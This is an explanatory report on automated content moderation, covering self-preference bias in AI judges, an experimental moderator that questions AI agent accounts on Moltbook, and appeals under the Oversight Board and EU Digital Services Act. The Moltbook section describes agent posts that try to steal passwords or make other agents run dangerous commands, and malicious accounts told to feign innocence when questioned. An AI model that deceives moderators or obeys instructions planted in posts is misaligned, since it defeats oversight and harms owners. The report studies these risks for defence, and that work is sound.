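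| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Difference | Competitors it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
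| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The last column again shows that win rates are a misleading measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges usually ranked it near the top too. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first less often but was far more biased.

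Scores can also mislead. On a rubric scored out of five, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet ranked those answers more than two places higher than they did. Presumably it scored every answer strictly, but its own slightly less strictly.

Ansari and colleagues repeated the test with 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations. Self-preference was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly depend on conversation length. The planned review by physicians is incomplete, so it is unclear whether the models that ranked their own answers higher were wrong to do so.

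### Why the results conflict

The two calculations can be compared as win rates. An answer that moves up 1.22 places beats 1.22 more of its seven competitors, which raises its win rate by about 17 percentage points. A judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down, and allowing for this reduces the increase to about 15 points. The comparable figure in Żatuchin's reanalysis was 1.9 points. The way the premium was measured can't explain such a large gap, so the task or the models are more likely to be the cause.

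One difference is that the product experiment compared each AI description with human text, so a judge favouring AI prose could choose the AI version without identifying which model wrote it. The medical judges had to choose among eight AI answers, where the differences between models matter more.

The medical answers also differed in substance. Product descriptions by different models contained much the same facts, but each model drew on its own training to answer the medical questions. If that training led a model to identify a certain drug as the right treatment, the model will probably recommend that drug when writing and favour answers that recommend it when judging. Żatuchin offers a similar explanation for an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models read one passage found by a search and one written by a model. The own-model premium in that experiment was 14.8 points,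 close to the medical result.

An experiment that removed writing style gives some evidence against this explanation. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models chose consistently, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. But after accounting for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, the researchers found no reliable preference for a model's own picks. Agreement with its own choices was apparently not enough to make a judge favour them. Such agreement may matter more for medical facts than for story ideas, or the preference may depend on wording, which was identical for every model in this experiment.

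The medical figures also suggest that judges aren't responding only to their own text. Ansari and colleagues report that judges from the same company ranked their company's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. They say that this average can't separate a model's preference for itself from its preference for the company's other model, but the two published averages together allow an estimate. Let x be the advantage that an answer gets from its own model, compared with judges from other companies, and y the advantage it gets from the company's other model. If both judges count equally, then

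(x + y) / 2 = 1.27 and x − y / 7 = 1.22,

so x is about 1.4 places and y about 1.2. Most of the apparent self-preference would then extend to the company's other model, which may have similar training, habits of writing and medical opinions. The studies that Żatuchin reviews found family effects of about 3 to 12 percentage points in other tasks, though he found none between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The choice of model may be another reason the results differ. Without the two OpenAI judges, the average in the medical study falls from 1.22 places to about 0.77. In the experiment with 20 judges, results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. There may therefore be no single answer for all AI judges, and a platform should test the model it uses.

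To separate style from opinion, researchers could give all the models the same medical facts and ask them only to write the answer. If the judges still showed the preference, wording would be the likely cause; otherwise, they had mainly been favouring answers that matched their own medical opinions.

### Telling a judge who wrote the text

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled the story selections as either the judge's own or another language model's. The label was false in half of the evaluations. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, and the effect was the same whether the label was true or not. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

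The effect also appeared when the models judged research proposals, though it was smaller. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of ten, but lowered the score for feasibility by about 0.1.

Naming the models had a different result in the medical study. When the researchers repeated the ranking for 200 questions and showed which model wrote each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. This may be because the words "your own selection" explicitly identify the work as the judge's own, whereas a judge may not connect a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol with itself. A model's reputation could also affect the ranking, since a judge that had learned that Claude models write good medical answers might move those answers up.

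The 2024 experiment also had mixed results when the researchers put names on the summaries. On one of its two collections of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each preferred the summary labelled with its own name, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. On the other collection, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

### Which remedies help

Hiding who wrote a text takes almost no effort and prevents labels from affecting the score. It does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own writing, because the AI judges in the medical experiment favoured their own answers without seeing any names.

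Giving judges a rubric didn't help in the medical study. On a sample of 100 questions, the average self-preference was 1.22 places with a rubric and 1.26 without one. Asking narrower questions may work better. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and decided the winner by majority. They report that this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the models with the strongest biases.

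That method assumes a judge can tell the qualities apart. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a panel of three AI judges agreed closely with experts overall, but its scores for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency were hard to distinguish. A majority vote among five questions adds little if they all measure the same general impression.

Żatuchin's review cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in the same style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Rewriting could suit essay competitions, but it would be risky in moderation because it might remove the insult that broke the rules.

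When a panel of models judges the same text, each model's self-preference has less weight. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the full panel of eight gave them 4.3. The other seven judges alone gave them 4.7, so including Sol still moved its answers up by almost 0.4 places. Excluding a model from judging its own text would remove that advantage, and excluding its whole family would be safer.

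Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. Every model favoured its own captions after the researchers adjusted for caption quality and judge strictness. Some models in the same family also favoured each other. Combining several judges' scores reduced the bias and, they report, did not reduce performance.

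Panels bring smaller gains when the aim is to match human opinion. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, GPT-5 rated the answers much more harshly than the human evaluators did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more leniently. Even the best combinations of judges came only slightly closer to the human ratings.

A panel of AI judges can't correct a bias that its members share, such as favouring GPT-4's product descriptions, just as the six models in Zefr's earlier study couldn't correct one another on the videos they all misclassified. A platform could discover such a bias only by comparing the panel's judgments with people's.

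### From ranking text to enforcing a rule

The filters in Community Notes are fairly close to these experiments because they select the drafts that seem most helpful. Most moderation is different because the model usually reads one post at a time and decides whether it breaks a rule, and a badly written post can be acceptable.

None of these experiments measured false-alarm and miss rates separately for AI-written and human-written posts, so their percentages can't be converted into moderation error rates. It is also unclear whether a moderation model would be more lenient or stricter with AI text. It might miss more violations because the text is polite and fluent, or it might treat that fluency as a sign of spam.

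If there is such a bias, it will matter most for borderline posts. Suppose AI wording lowers the log-odds that a model assigns to a violation by 0.3. A post that would have scored 95% then scores about 93.4%, and the town forum, which removes posts automatically from 95%, would send it to a reviewer. The forum would still remove an obvious slur, because its score would barely drop from 99.9%. The same shift could therefore change many verdicts in a queue full of doubtful posts and very few elsewhere.

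A platform could test whether its AI judge favours AI-written text by using posts that people have already judged. It would have several models rewrite each post without changing its meaning, then ask people who don't know who wrote the versions whether each one breaks the rules. This check is needed because a rewrite can remove the violation. If a model changed "The rats are back in the square" to "Conditions in the square have deteriorated again", a judge would be right to pass the new version. The platform would keep only the pairs where people gave both versions the same verdict, then compare how often the judge misses violations and flags harmless posts in the originals and in the rewrites.

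The test would need roughly 1,800 violating posts of each kind to detect an increase in the miss rate from 10% to 13% with 80% power, though comparing two versions of the same post would probably reduce that number. If 1% of posts break the rules, a random sample would need about 180,000 posts to contain 1,800 violations.

An experiment with several writing models and several judges would produce a table like the invented one, but with error rates instead of win rates. If each judge missed more violations in text from its own model family, the platform could have another company's model check those posts. If every judge missed more violations in AI text, switching models wouldn't help, and anyone could make a harmful post harder to catch by asking a chatbot to rewrite it. People who write their own posts would then face stricter moderation than people who use AI.

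## Bot-Mod: an AI moderator that questions AI accounts

On a few social networks, the accounts belong to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to post and reply for their owners. The best known is Moltbook, a Reddit-style site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026. Agents write and vote there, and people are meant only to watch. Meta agreed to buy Moltbook six weeks later and brought its team into Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

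A moderator can question an AI account before deciding about its post, because an AI agent will usually answer. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University built an experimental moderator, Bot-Mod, that does this. It found hidden malicious instructions more reliably than a model that only read the post. But it seems to have wrongly flagged many harmless accounts, especially when it judged comments.

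### How Moltbook was moderated

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that owners install on their own computers. The owner writes files that set the agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits. Every 30 minutes the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, according to *Form Without Function* by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026). Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents when Meta bought it, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only about 121,000 had posted by March 9, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) later counted about 185,000 active agents.

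Schlicht left much of the moderation to his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, which deleted spam and banned accounts, according to Mediafax's *Moltbook*. When Moltbook capped what new accounts could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from about 33 to 4. A ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community cut such posts by 83%, but other posts fell too, so the share promoting cryptocurrency dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. In late February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became visible. The share of posts flagged as spam then rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, although Moltbook had loosened its rules on following other accounts at the same time.

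Users did almost no moderating themselves. Of the 6.7 million comments, 1,084 received a downvote. The ten accounts that produced the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents largely ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, unless it was a step in the checklist.

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days. It found that 18.28% were toxic, manipulative or malicious, and 1.48% were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or get other agents to run dangerous commands. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who included comments and covered a longer period, found 27.6% and 7.2%. The 1.48% is probably the most reliable of these figures because a security expert reviewed the posts behind it. Manipulative posts make up most of the 18.28%, and 10a Labs' reviewers and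 its classifier disagreed most often about those posts.

### What a single post leaves out

Suppose an agent complains in a cryptocurrency community about high fees and mentions a small tool that saved it money. Its owner may have told it to share useful tips, or may sell the tool and have told the agent to recommend it while sounding neutral. The post could be the same in either case, and Moltbook can't read the agent's instructions because they are on the owner's computer.

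Ten earlier posts praising the same tool would help a moderator judge an account, but a new account has no earlier posts. Moderation mistakes can also do more damage than on a site for people, because many of the readers are agents that can open files and run commands. A friendly question about how other agents publish their software might lead one of them to post its owner's passwords.

People can also write the posts themselves. 10a Labs notes that anyone can post by script through an agent's account and have a language model solve the maths puzzle. One burst of spam reached about 5,000 posts in a minute.

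### From a first guess to a verdict

Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Moltbook Moderation*, assume that every account has one of five intentions. It may want to take part honestly, extract sensitive information, push a narrative, covertly promote something, or spam. Only the honest intention counts as harmless. Bot-Mod works as follows:

1. An ordinary filter removes openly harmful posts. Bot-Mod examines the rest, or only those that a cheap classifier finds suspicious.
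2. The moderating model reads the post and the community's name, and picks the likeliest intention. It does this five times with some randomness, and the majority answer becomes its first estimate.
3. It writes a question about the poster's motives and sends it to the account. Its instructions say that the account must not know this is a test.
4. It votes five more times with the answer in view, then asks a follow-up question and votes again.
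5. It votes eleven times on the whole conversation. If the majority picks anything other than honest participation, Bot-Mod rejects the post.

In theory, each answer should change the estimate according to Bayes' rule:

new odds of promotion = old odds × P(answer if promoting) / P(answer if honest).

Suppose the moderator estimates a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that the agent with the money-saving tool is promoting it. The moderator asks the agent what it would recommend to a beginner, and the agent names only that tool. If a promoter is three times as likely as an honest agent to answer this way, the odds rise to 9 to 7, or a 56% chance.

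Bot-Mod has the language model weigh the answers and uses the votes in place of calculated probabilities. The paper describes the procedure as a form of Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that estimates several unknowns by updating each in turn while holding the others fixed. Here the two unknowns are the intention and the verdict, but the verdict follows from the intention. In practice, Bot-Mod takes repeated votes as the conversation grows.

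Another AI, Claude Opus 4.7, worked out most of Bot-Mod's details by rewriting the prompts and the procedure over 107 experiments and keeping 18 of the changes. The score rose from 0.543 to 0.710 on the cases used for development, but only from 0.555 to 0.666 on the test cases, so some of the changes probably helped only on the development cases.

### Accounts with assigned intentions

GPT-5 wrote 300 harmless and 300 malicious sets of instructions for accounts in seven Moltbook communities. The malicious ones told the agent to hide its aim. GPT-5.1 then tried to identify the intention behind each set, and the researchers discarded sets whose intention it misidentified or that it rated unsuited to the community. Of the 473 that remained, they used 189 for development and 284 for testing. Three small models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) played the accounts, writing the posts and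 comments and answering the moderator's questions. Qwen3-8B was also the moderator.

The correct answers in this experiment are unusually clear because the researchers knew what each account had been told to do and didn't need a panel to agree on it. But the filtering removed 125 of the 300 malicious sets of instructions and only 2 of the harmless ones, so Bot-Mod was never tested on many of the malicious instructions that were hardest to categorise. It is also unknown how closely the invented instructions resemble those of real Moltbook agents.

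### Results, and what F1 hides

F1 combines precision with the share of malicious accounts caught. If C is the number caught, W the number of harmless accounts wrongly flagged and M the number missed, then

F1 = 2C / (2C + W + M).

Al-Lawati and colleagues also report a composite score, which combines this F1 with a score for naming the right kind of malicious intention. The table gives both scores, averaged over posts and comments and over the three models that played the accounts.

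| Method | Composite score | F1, malicious or not |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the text | 0.584 | 0.600 |
| Small classifier trained on the development cases | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Bot-Mod's first estimate, before any questions | 0.597 | 0.629 |
| Bot-Mod, after its questions | 0.666 | 0.715 |

The first estimate uses Bot-Mod's improved instructions but no answers, so comparing it with the full system helps show what the questions add. Bot-Mod's plain F1 was 0.115 higher than that of a single reading, and the first estimate accounts for only 0.029 of that gain. Most of the rest presumably comes from the questions, since taking eleven votes on the text alone was no better than reading it once. In communities not used during development, Bot-Mod's plain F1 was still 0.715, against 0.660 for the first estimate. When Mistral played the accounts in those communities, however, the first estimate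 had the higher composite score (0.665 against 0.643), mainly because it was better at identifying the intentions behind posts.

Questioning accounts improved results more on comments than on posts. Bot-Mod's plain F1 was 0.77 on posts, against 0.70 for a single reading, and 0.66 on comments, against 0.50. Questions probably help more on comments because they are shorter and give the moderator less information. The trained classifier also scored 0.77 on posts without asking anything, but its score fell to 0.68 in unfamiliar communities, where Bot-Mod stayed at 0.77.

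The published scores allow an estimate of how often Bot-Mod flags harmless accounts, which F1 alone doesn't show. The test had 106 malicious accounts, each played by three models, which makes 318 malicious cases. The scores for just these cases imply that Bot-Mod caught 246 of them on posts. With an F1 of 0.77, it must also have wrongly flagged about 75 of the 534 harmless cases (2 × 246 / 0.77 − 246 − 318), or 14%. The same calculation for comments gives more than a quarter. The rate on comments was about 14% for accounts that Qwen played and about 40% for those that Llama played, although the F1 scores were fairly close, at 0.60 and 0.65. These estimates are rough, because the F1 scores are averages over three runs and the counts may come from a single run. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the false-alarm rate as low.

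On a network where 5% of accounts were malicious, fewer than a quarter of Bot-Mod's flags on posts would be right at these rates.

### Accounts that lie or don't answer

Al-Lawati and colleagues tested one form of deception by telling the malicious accounts to behave harmlessly if a moderator questioned them. Judging by the published scores, Bot-Mod caught 246 of the 318 malicious cases on posts without this instruction and 254 with it. On comments, the number fell from 230 to 210.

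The researchers think the denials backfired on posts because they contradicted signs of promotion or prying in the text. Comments contain fewer such signs, so the moderator depends more on the answers. If an agent can answer exactly as an honest one would, the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the answers don't change the moderator's estimate.

A single added sentence is a weak attack, and small models are worse at deception than the models an attacker could use now. In familiar communities, Bot-Mod already did worst against accounts played by Qwen. Qwen was also the moderator, so a preference for its own text might have contributed. But the small trained classifier, which shares no model with those accounts, also did worst against them. This supports the researchers' view that Qwen was better at hiding its aims.

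The accounts in the experiment always answered, but real ones may not. Treating silence as a sign of guilt would be risky on Moltbook, because agents there tend to do only what is on their checklist, so an innocent one might not answer. Moltbook would have to add answering moderators to the checklist. Even then, an agent that checks in every 30 minutes could take about an hour to answer two questions, and Moltbook would have to hold the post or leave it up in the meantime.

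An honest agent may also have good reasons to refuse. Its owner might have told it to keep its instructions private, and a stranger who asks about them could be doing what Bot-Mod itself classifies as extracting sensitive information. If agents learned to answer anyone who claimed to be a moderator, attackers would soon pose as moderators. Moltbook could reduce this risk by sending questions through a channel that other accounts can't use. It still couldn't tell whether the agent that answered was the one that wrote the post, or whether the owner had typed the answer.

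Al-Lawati and colleagues also left out both malicious aims that don't fit any of their categories and attacks on the moderator, such as posts containing instructions for it.

### The cost of a conversation

Bot-Mod needs up to 28 calls to a language model per case: five votes at the start, a question and five votes in each of two rounds, and eleven votes at the end. Moltbook received roughly 200,000 posts and comments a day in the period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, so questioning the account behind each one would take up to 5.6 million calls a day. Calls to models this small are cheap, but a stronger moderator would cost more, and owners would have to pay for their agents' answers.

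Questioning only suspicious accounts would save most of this, but it would miss the accounts that arouse no suspicion, which are the ones Bot-Mod is meant to find. Questioning each new account once, and a few accounts at random after that, might be a better compromise. The researchers add that an attacker could flood the network with borderline posts to use up the moderator's computing budget.

### Questioning people

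Bot-Mod has only questioned AI accounts, and its method would be hard to justify with people. It conceals the purpose of its questions, then rejects a post based on a motive it has inferred. A person might answer badly because they don't know the language well, or refuse because the subject is private. Someone criticising a government could reasonably fear an official-sounding question about their goals. At a false-alarm rate of 14%, about one in seven innocent people it questioned would have their posts rejected.

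Openly asking authors what they meant would be easier to defend. For the post about rats in the town square, the forum could ask whether "rats" meant animals, explain why it was asking, and let the author decline without penalty. A user who meant the asylum seekers could lie, so the answer alone shouldn't settle the case. But the author could add a photo of the rats or a link to an earlier complaint, which a reviewer could check.

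## Appeals and outside review: the Oversight Board and the EU's Digital Services Act

When a moderation model is confident and wrong, a human reviewer usually sees the case only if someone complains. Users of Facebook and Instagram can appeal to Meta and then, for individual posts, to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, also gives users the right to complain to the platform and to take the dispute to an independent body. These routes have corrected millions of decisions, but they reveal little about how many mistakes remain.

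### The first case about a whole account

Until 2026 the Oversight Board reviewed only individual posts. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on June 4, 2026, was its first ruling on a permanently disabled account. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta also sent the Board three more posts: a sexual insult against the same journalist, an anti-gay slur against politicians, and a photo of a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, with a call to deport them.

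Meta can give an account a strike for most violations. Strikes expire after a year, but if an account collects enough of them, Meta restricts its features and eventually disables it. Meta can also disable an account at once for an "egregious" violation, such as a credible threat of violence. This account was close to the strike limit but hadn't reached it, so Meta based the ban on the threats. The Board agreed with the ban and with the removal of all five posts.

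The Board was much less satisfied with Meta's procedures. One of Meta's public pages lists a possible 30-day posting ban after five strikes, and another lists it after ten. Instagram has no penalty between a ban on live broadcasts and a permanent ban. Meta had restricted this account ten times, but only from going live. Reviewers had little more than broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity" for deciding when a violation was egregious, and the Board worried that they would treat similar accounts differently.

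Meta had also failed to review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed the insult but not the threats, which it found only on a second review. The case was about how Meta bans people, but it also involved two serious moderation failures that came to light because the victim had contacts inside the company.

The Board set out principles for all platforms rather than formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot. It said companies should tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played, let them explain their appeals in writing, and publish how many accounts they disable under each rule. The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process", and it wants platforms to prioritize human review in edge cases. According to MediaPost's *Meta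 Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised an update after reviewing what it called the Board's recommendations.

The case itself is weak evidence about automated bans. Meta chose it, and the company's internal experts made the final decision. The Board's concerns about automation come mostly from more than 750 public comments. Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these accounts anecdotal, and it can't yet investigate such complaints itself. McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, explains that the Board has no mandate to accept users' appeals about accounts, although Meta disables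 billions of them a year. (Most of those are presumably fake.)

### A fake war video that nobody reviewed

On June 15, 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users filed nine reports against it, but Meta's automated systems never gave it enough priority to reach a human reviewer. A classifier also sent it to outside fact-checkers that day, but they never rated it because Meta flags more material than they can check.

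The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, issued in March 2026, explains why the video had no label. Meta could automatically detect and label AI-generated still images, but it relied on uploaders to disclose AI use in videos. Its stronger "High Risk AI" label required a decision by an in-house policy team, and nobody had referred the case to that team. Meta had activated its crisis protocol for the war, but this did not change its automated moderation.

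Meta had left the video up because its misinformation policy calls for removing a post only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). When its policy team reviewed the video, the team thought it was too late for a label to matter. The Board agreed that the video did not meet the threshold for removal, but ruled that Meta should have applied the High Risk AI label. After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated, found fake identities and artificial engagement, and disabled three accounts, which took down the page and the video.

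Meta had therefore missed both a post that needed a label and a page that broke its rules. The war lasted 12 days, and the ruling came almost nine months after the post. The ruling also depended on luck, because the user who appealed had complained about "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was fake.

The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its broader recommendations are not, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. It made seven recommendations in this case. Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, reports in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta declined to write a separate standard for AI-generated content, said its existing work already covered another recommendation, had partly implemented three, and was assessing whether two were feasible. One of those two is to make escalation from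 automated systems easier so that Meta can apply High Risk labels far more often, which would have helped most directly here. Mansour says a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years, but he also credits Meta with fully or partly implementing 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

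### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Board covers only Meta and takes few cases, while the DSA applies to online platforms generally, apart from the smallest companies. The table summarises the four articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) that matter most for automated moderation.

| Article | What a platform must do | What the wording leaves open |
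|---|---|---|
| 15 | Publish a report at least once a year with the number of complaints and reversals, and with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation | How to measure accuracy |
| 17 | Give the user a clear and specific reason for a restriction, and disclose any use of automation in finding the post or making the decision | How much detail is enough |
| 20 | Let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and have qualified staff supervise the decisions | How closely a person must look at each complaint |
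| 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified dispute body that the user chooses | Whether to follow the body's decision, which is not binding |

The Digital Services Act lets software remove a post without human involvement, but it restricts automation in handling the complaint that follows. Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires platforms to decide complaints "not solely on the basis of automated means". A reviewer who rereads the post and the user's explanation clearly meets this requirement, but it is less clear whether a reviewer who approves a model's recommendations every few seconds does.

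Most of these disputes are about the platforms' own rules. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's terms rather than responding to a report of illegal content, according to European Commission figures that Stieffatre cites in *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years*.

Article 17 separates finding a post from deciding what to do about it, and a platform's automation share depends on which of the two it counts. If software finds 95 of every 100 posts that a platform removes, and people make the decision on 60 of the 100, the platform could truthfully call its removals 95% or 40% automated. Error rates also vary with the method, since one platform might have experts re-judge a sample of removals while another counts only the removals it reversed on appeal. So the automation shares and error rates that Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X publish can't be ranked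 against each other without checking what each company counted.

Article 42 also requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. This should expose poor results in Slovak or Maltese, but not in languages from outside the EU.

Users report that Article 17 often fails in practice. *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, an October 2026 article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes notices in which Meta cites a policy violation without naming the policy. A Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin lost a Facebook account and the Instagram accounts linked to it. When he followed the link to appeal, Meta told him that it was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't submitted any. Meta told netzpolitik.org that it gives reasons as the DSA requires.

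### Enforcement over appeals

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms, and its main action on appeals has been against Meta. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram gave users no way to explain an appeal or add evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. It also objected to unnecessary steps in the two platforms' process for reporting illegal content.

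On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will get a text box for appeals and can attach up to three files. They will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*).

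The text box should help even if a model reads the appeal first, because a second automated review without new information will mostly repeat the first. If users can attach a court document or explain that a post was satire, the second review can take that into account, though the model will also have to handle appeals from users who write whatever they think will change the decision.

Meta avoided a possible fine when the Commission closed its case. The Commission told netzpolitik.org that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with the law, and that it could open new proceedings (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). It currently has no open proceedings against Meta over content moderation or complaints. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what role automation will play. She also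 wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans.

National regulators also enforce parts of the law. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 and opened 26 proceedings, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень*. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account or service without an adequate reason.

### What one dispute body decided

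The most detailed results under Article 21 come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of those, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. It examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

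Counting the default rulings as reversals would raise the figure to 88%, but that figure would reflect platforms' cooperation more than their moderation. Headlines can easily confuse cooperation with moderation. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* reports a reversal rate of over three-quarters in the dispute centre's earlier results, but this includes cases that users won for procedural reasons.

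The next table gives the number of eligible disputes about each platform. Its two columns on overturned decisions cover only cases where the centre saw the content.

| Platform | Eligible disputes | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave a post up overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5,194 | 55% of 341 | 55% of 599 |
| Instagram | 4,955 | 47% of 167 | 71% of 770 |
| TikTok | 1,738 | 49% of 83 | 63% of 564 |
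| YouTube | 488 | – | 53% of 227 |

The centre does not handle disputes about X, and it gives no separate figure for removals on YouTube.

Account suspensions are almost absent from these results. More than 5,000 of the eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine. If it had examined 5,000 and overturned the same share, its overall reversal rate would have been about 44% instead of 59%. The 35% may be misleading, since platforms might find it easier to supply the content when the user had broken the rules. In some cases platforms told the centre that they couldn't locate the content at all, which is worrying if they had suspended someone for it.

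Meta's precision figures imply that roughly one in ten of its enforcement actions is a mistake, while the centre overturned 52% of the Facebook and Instagram removals it examined. Both figures could be right, because the centre reviews only removals that somebody disputed.

### Why appeals can't measure accuracy

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts. Users appeal 50 of the removals, and the platform reverses 20. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, we know only that 20 removals were wrong and 30 were right. Nobody has checked the other 950, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if all of those were right, to 97%, if all of them were wrong.

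The answer depends on who appeals. Let E be the true number of mistakes. Then the share of wrongful removals that are appealed is 20 / E, and the share of rightful removals that are appealed is 30 / (1,000 − E).

| True mistakes | Appeal rate, wrongly removed posts | Appeal rate, rightly removed posts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 400 | 5% | 5% |
| 970 | 2.1% | 100% |

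The share of successful appeals, 40%, equals the error rate only in the third row, where both groups appeal equally often. People with a good case probably appeal more often, so the true number of mistaken removals is likely below 400. Whether it is 30 or 300 matters a great deal, and it can be estimated only from a random sample that includes removals nobody appealed.

A platform could describe the same results as 98% accuracy, because it reversed only 2% of its removals. Article 15 doesn't clearly rule this out. The figure would rise if the platform made appeals harder to file, because it would then reverse fewer of its mistakes.

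Trends in appeal outcomes are no more reliable. Suppose 50 people appeal and 20 succeed. If Meta's new text box encourages 100 people to appeal instead, and 30 succeed, the success rate falls from 40% to 30% and the number of reversals rises from 20 to 30, even though the removals are the same.

The EU-wide totals have this limitation on a much larger scale. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. If those reversals were justified, platforms made at least that many mistakes, but the figures don't provide a useful upper limit.

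### Who complains, and about what

Missed violations are even harder to count through complaints. A person who loses an account knows it immediately and has a reason to object. When a violating post stays up, its author has no reason to complain, so somebody else has to see it, recognise the violation, report it and then challenge the platform's refusal to act. Most people stop long before that challenge. The Haifa video had more than 700,000 views, and one of the six people who reported it took the case to the Board. In a closed group whose members all agree with a hateful post, there may be nobody to report it.

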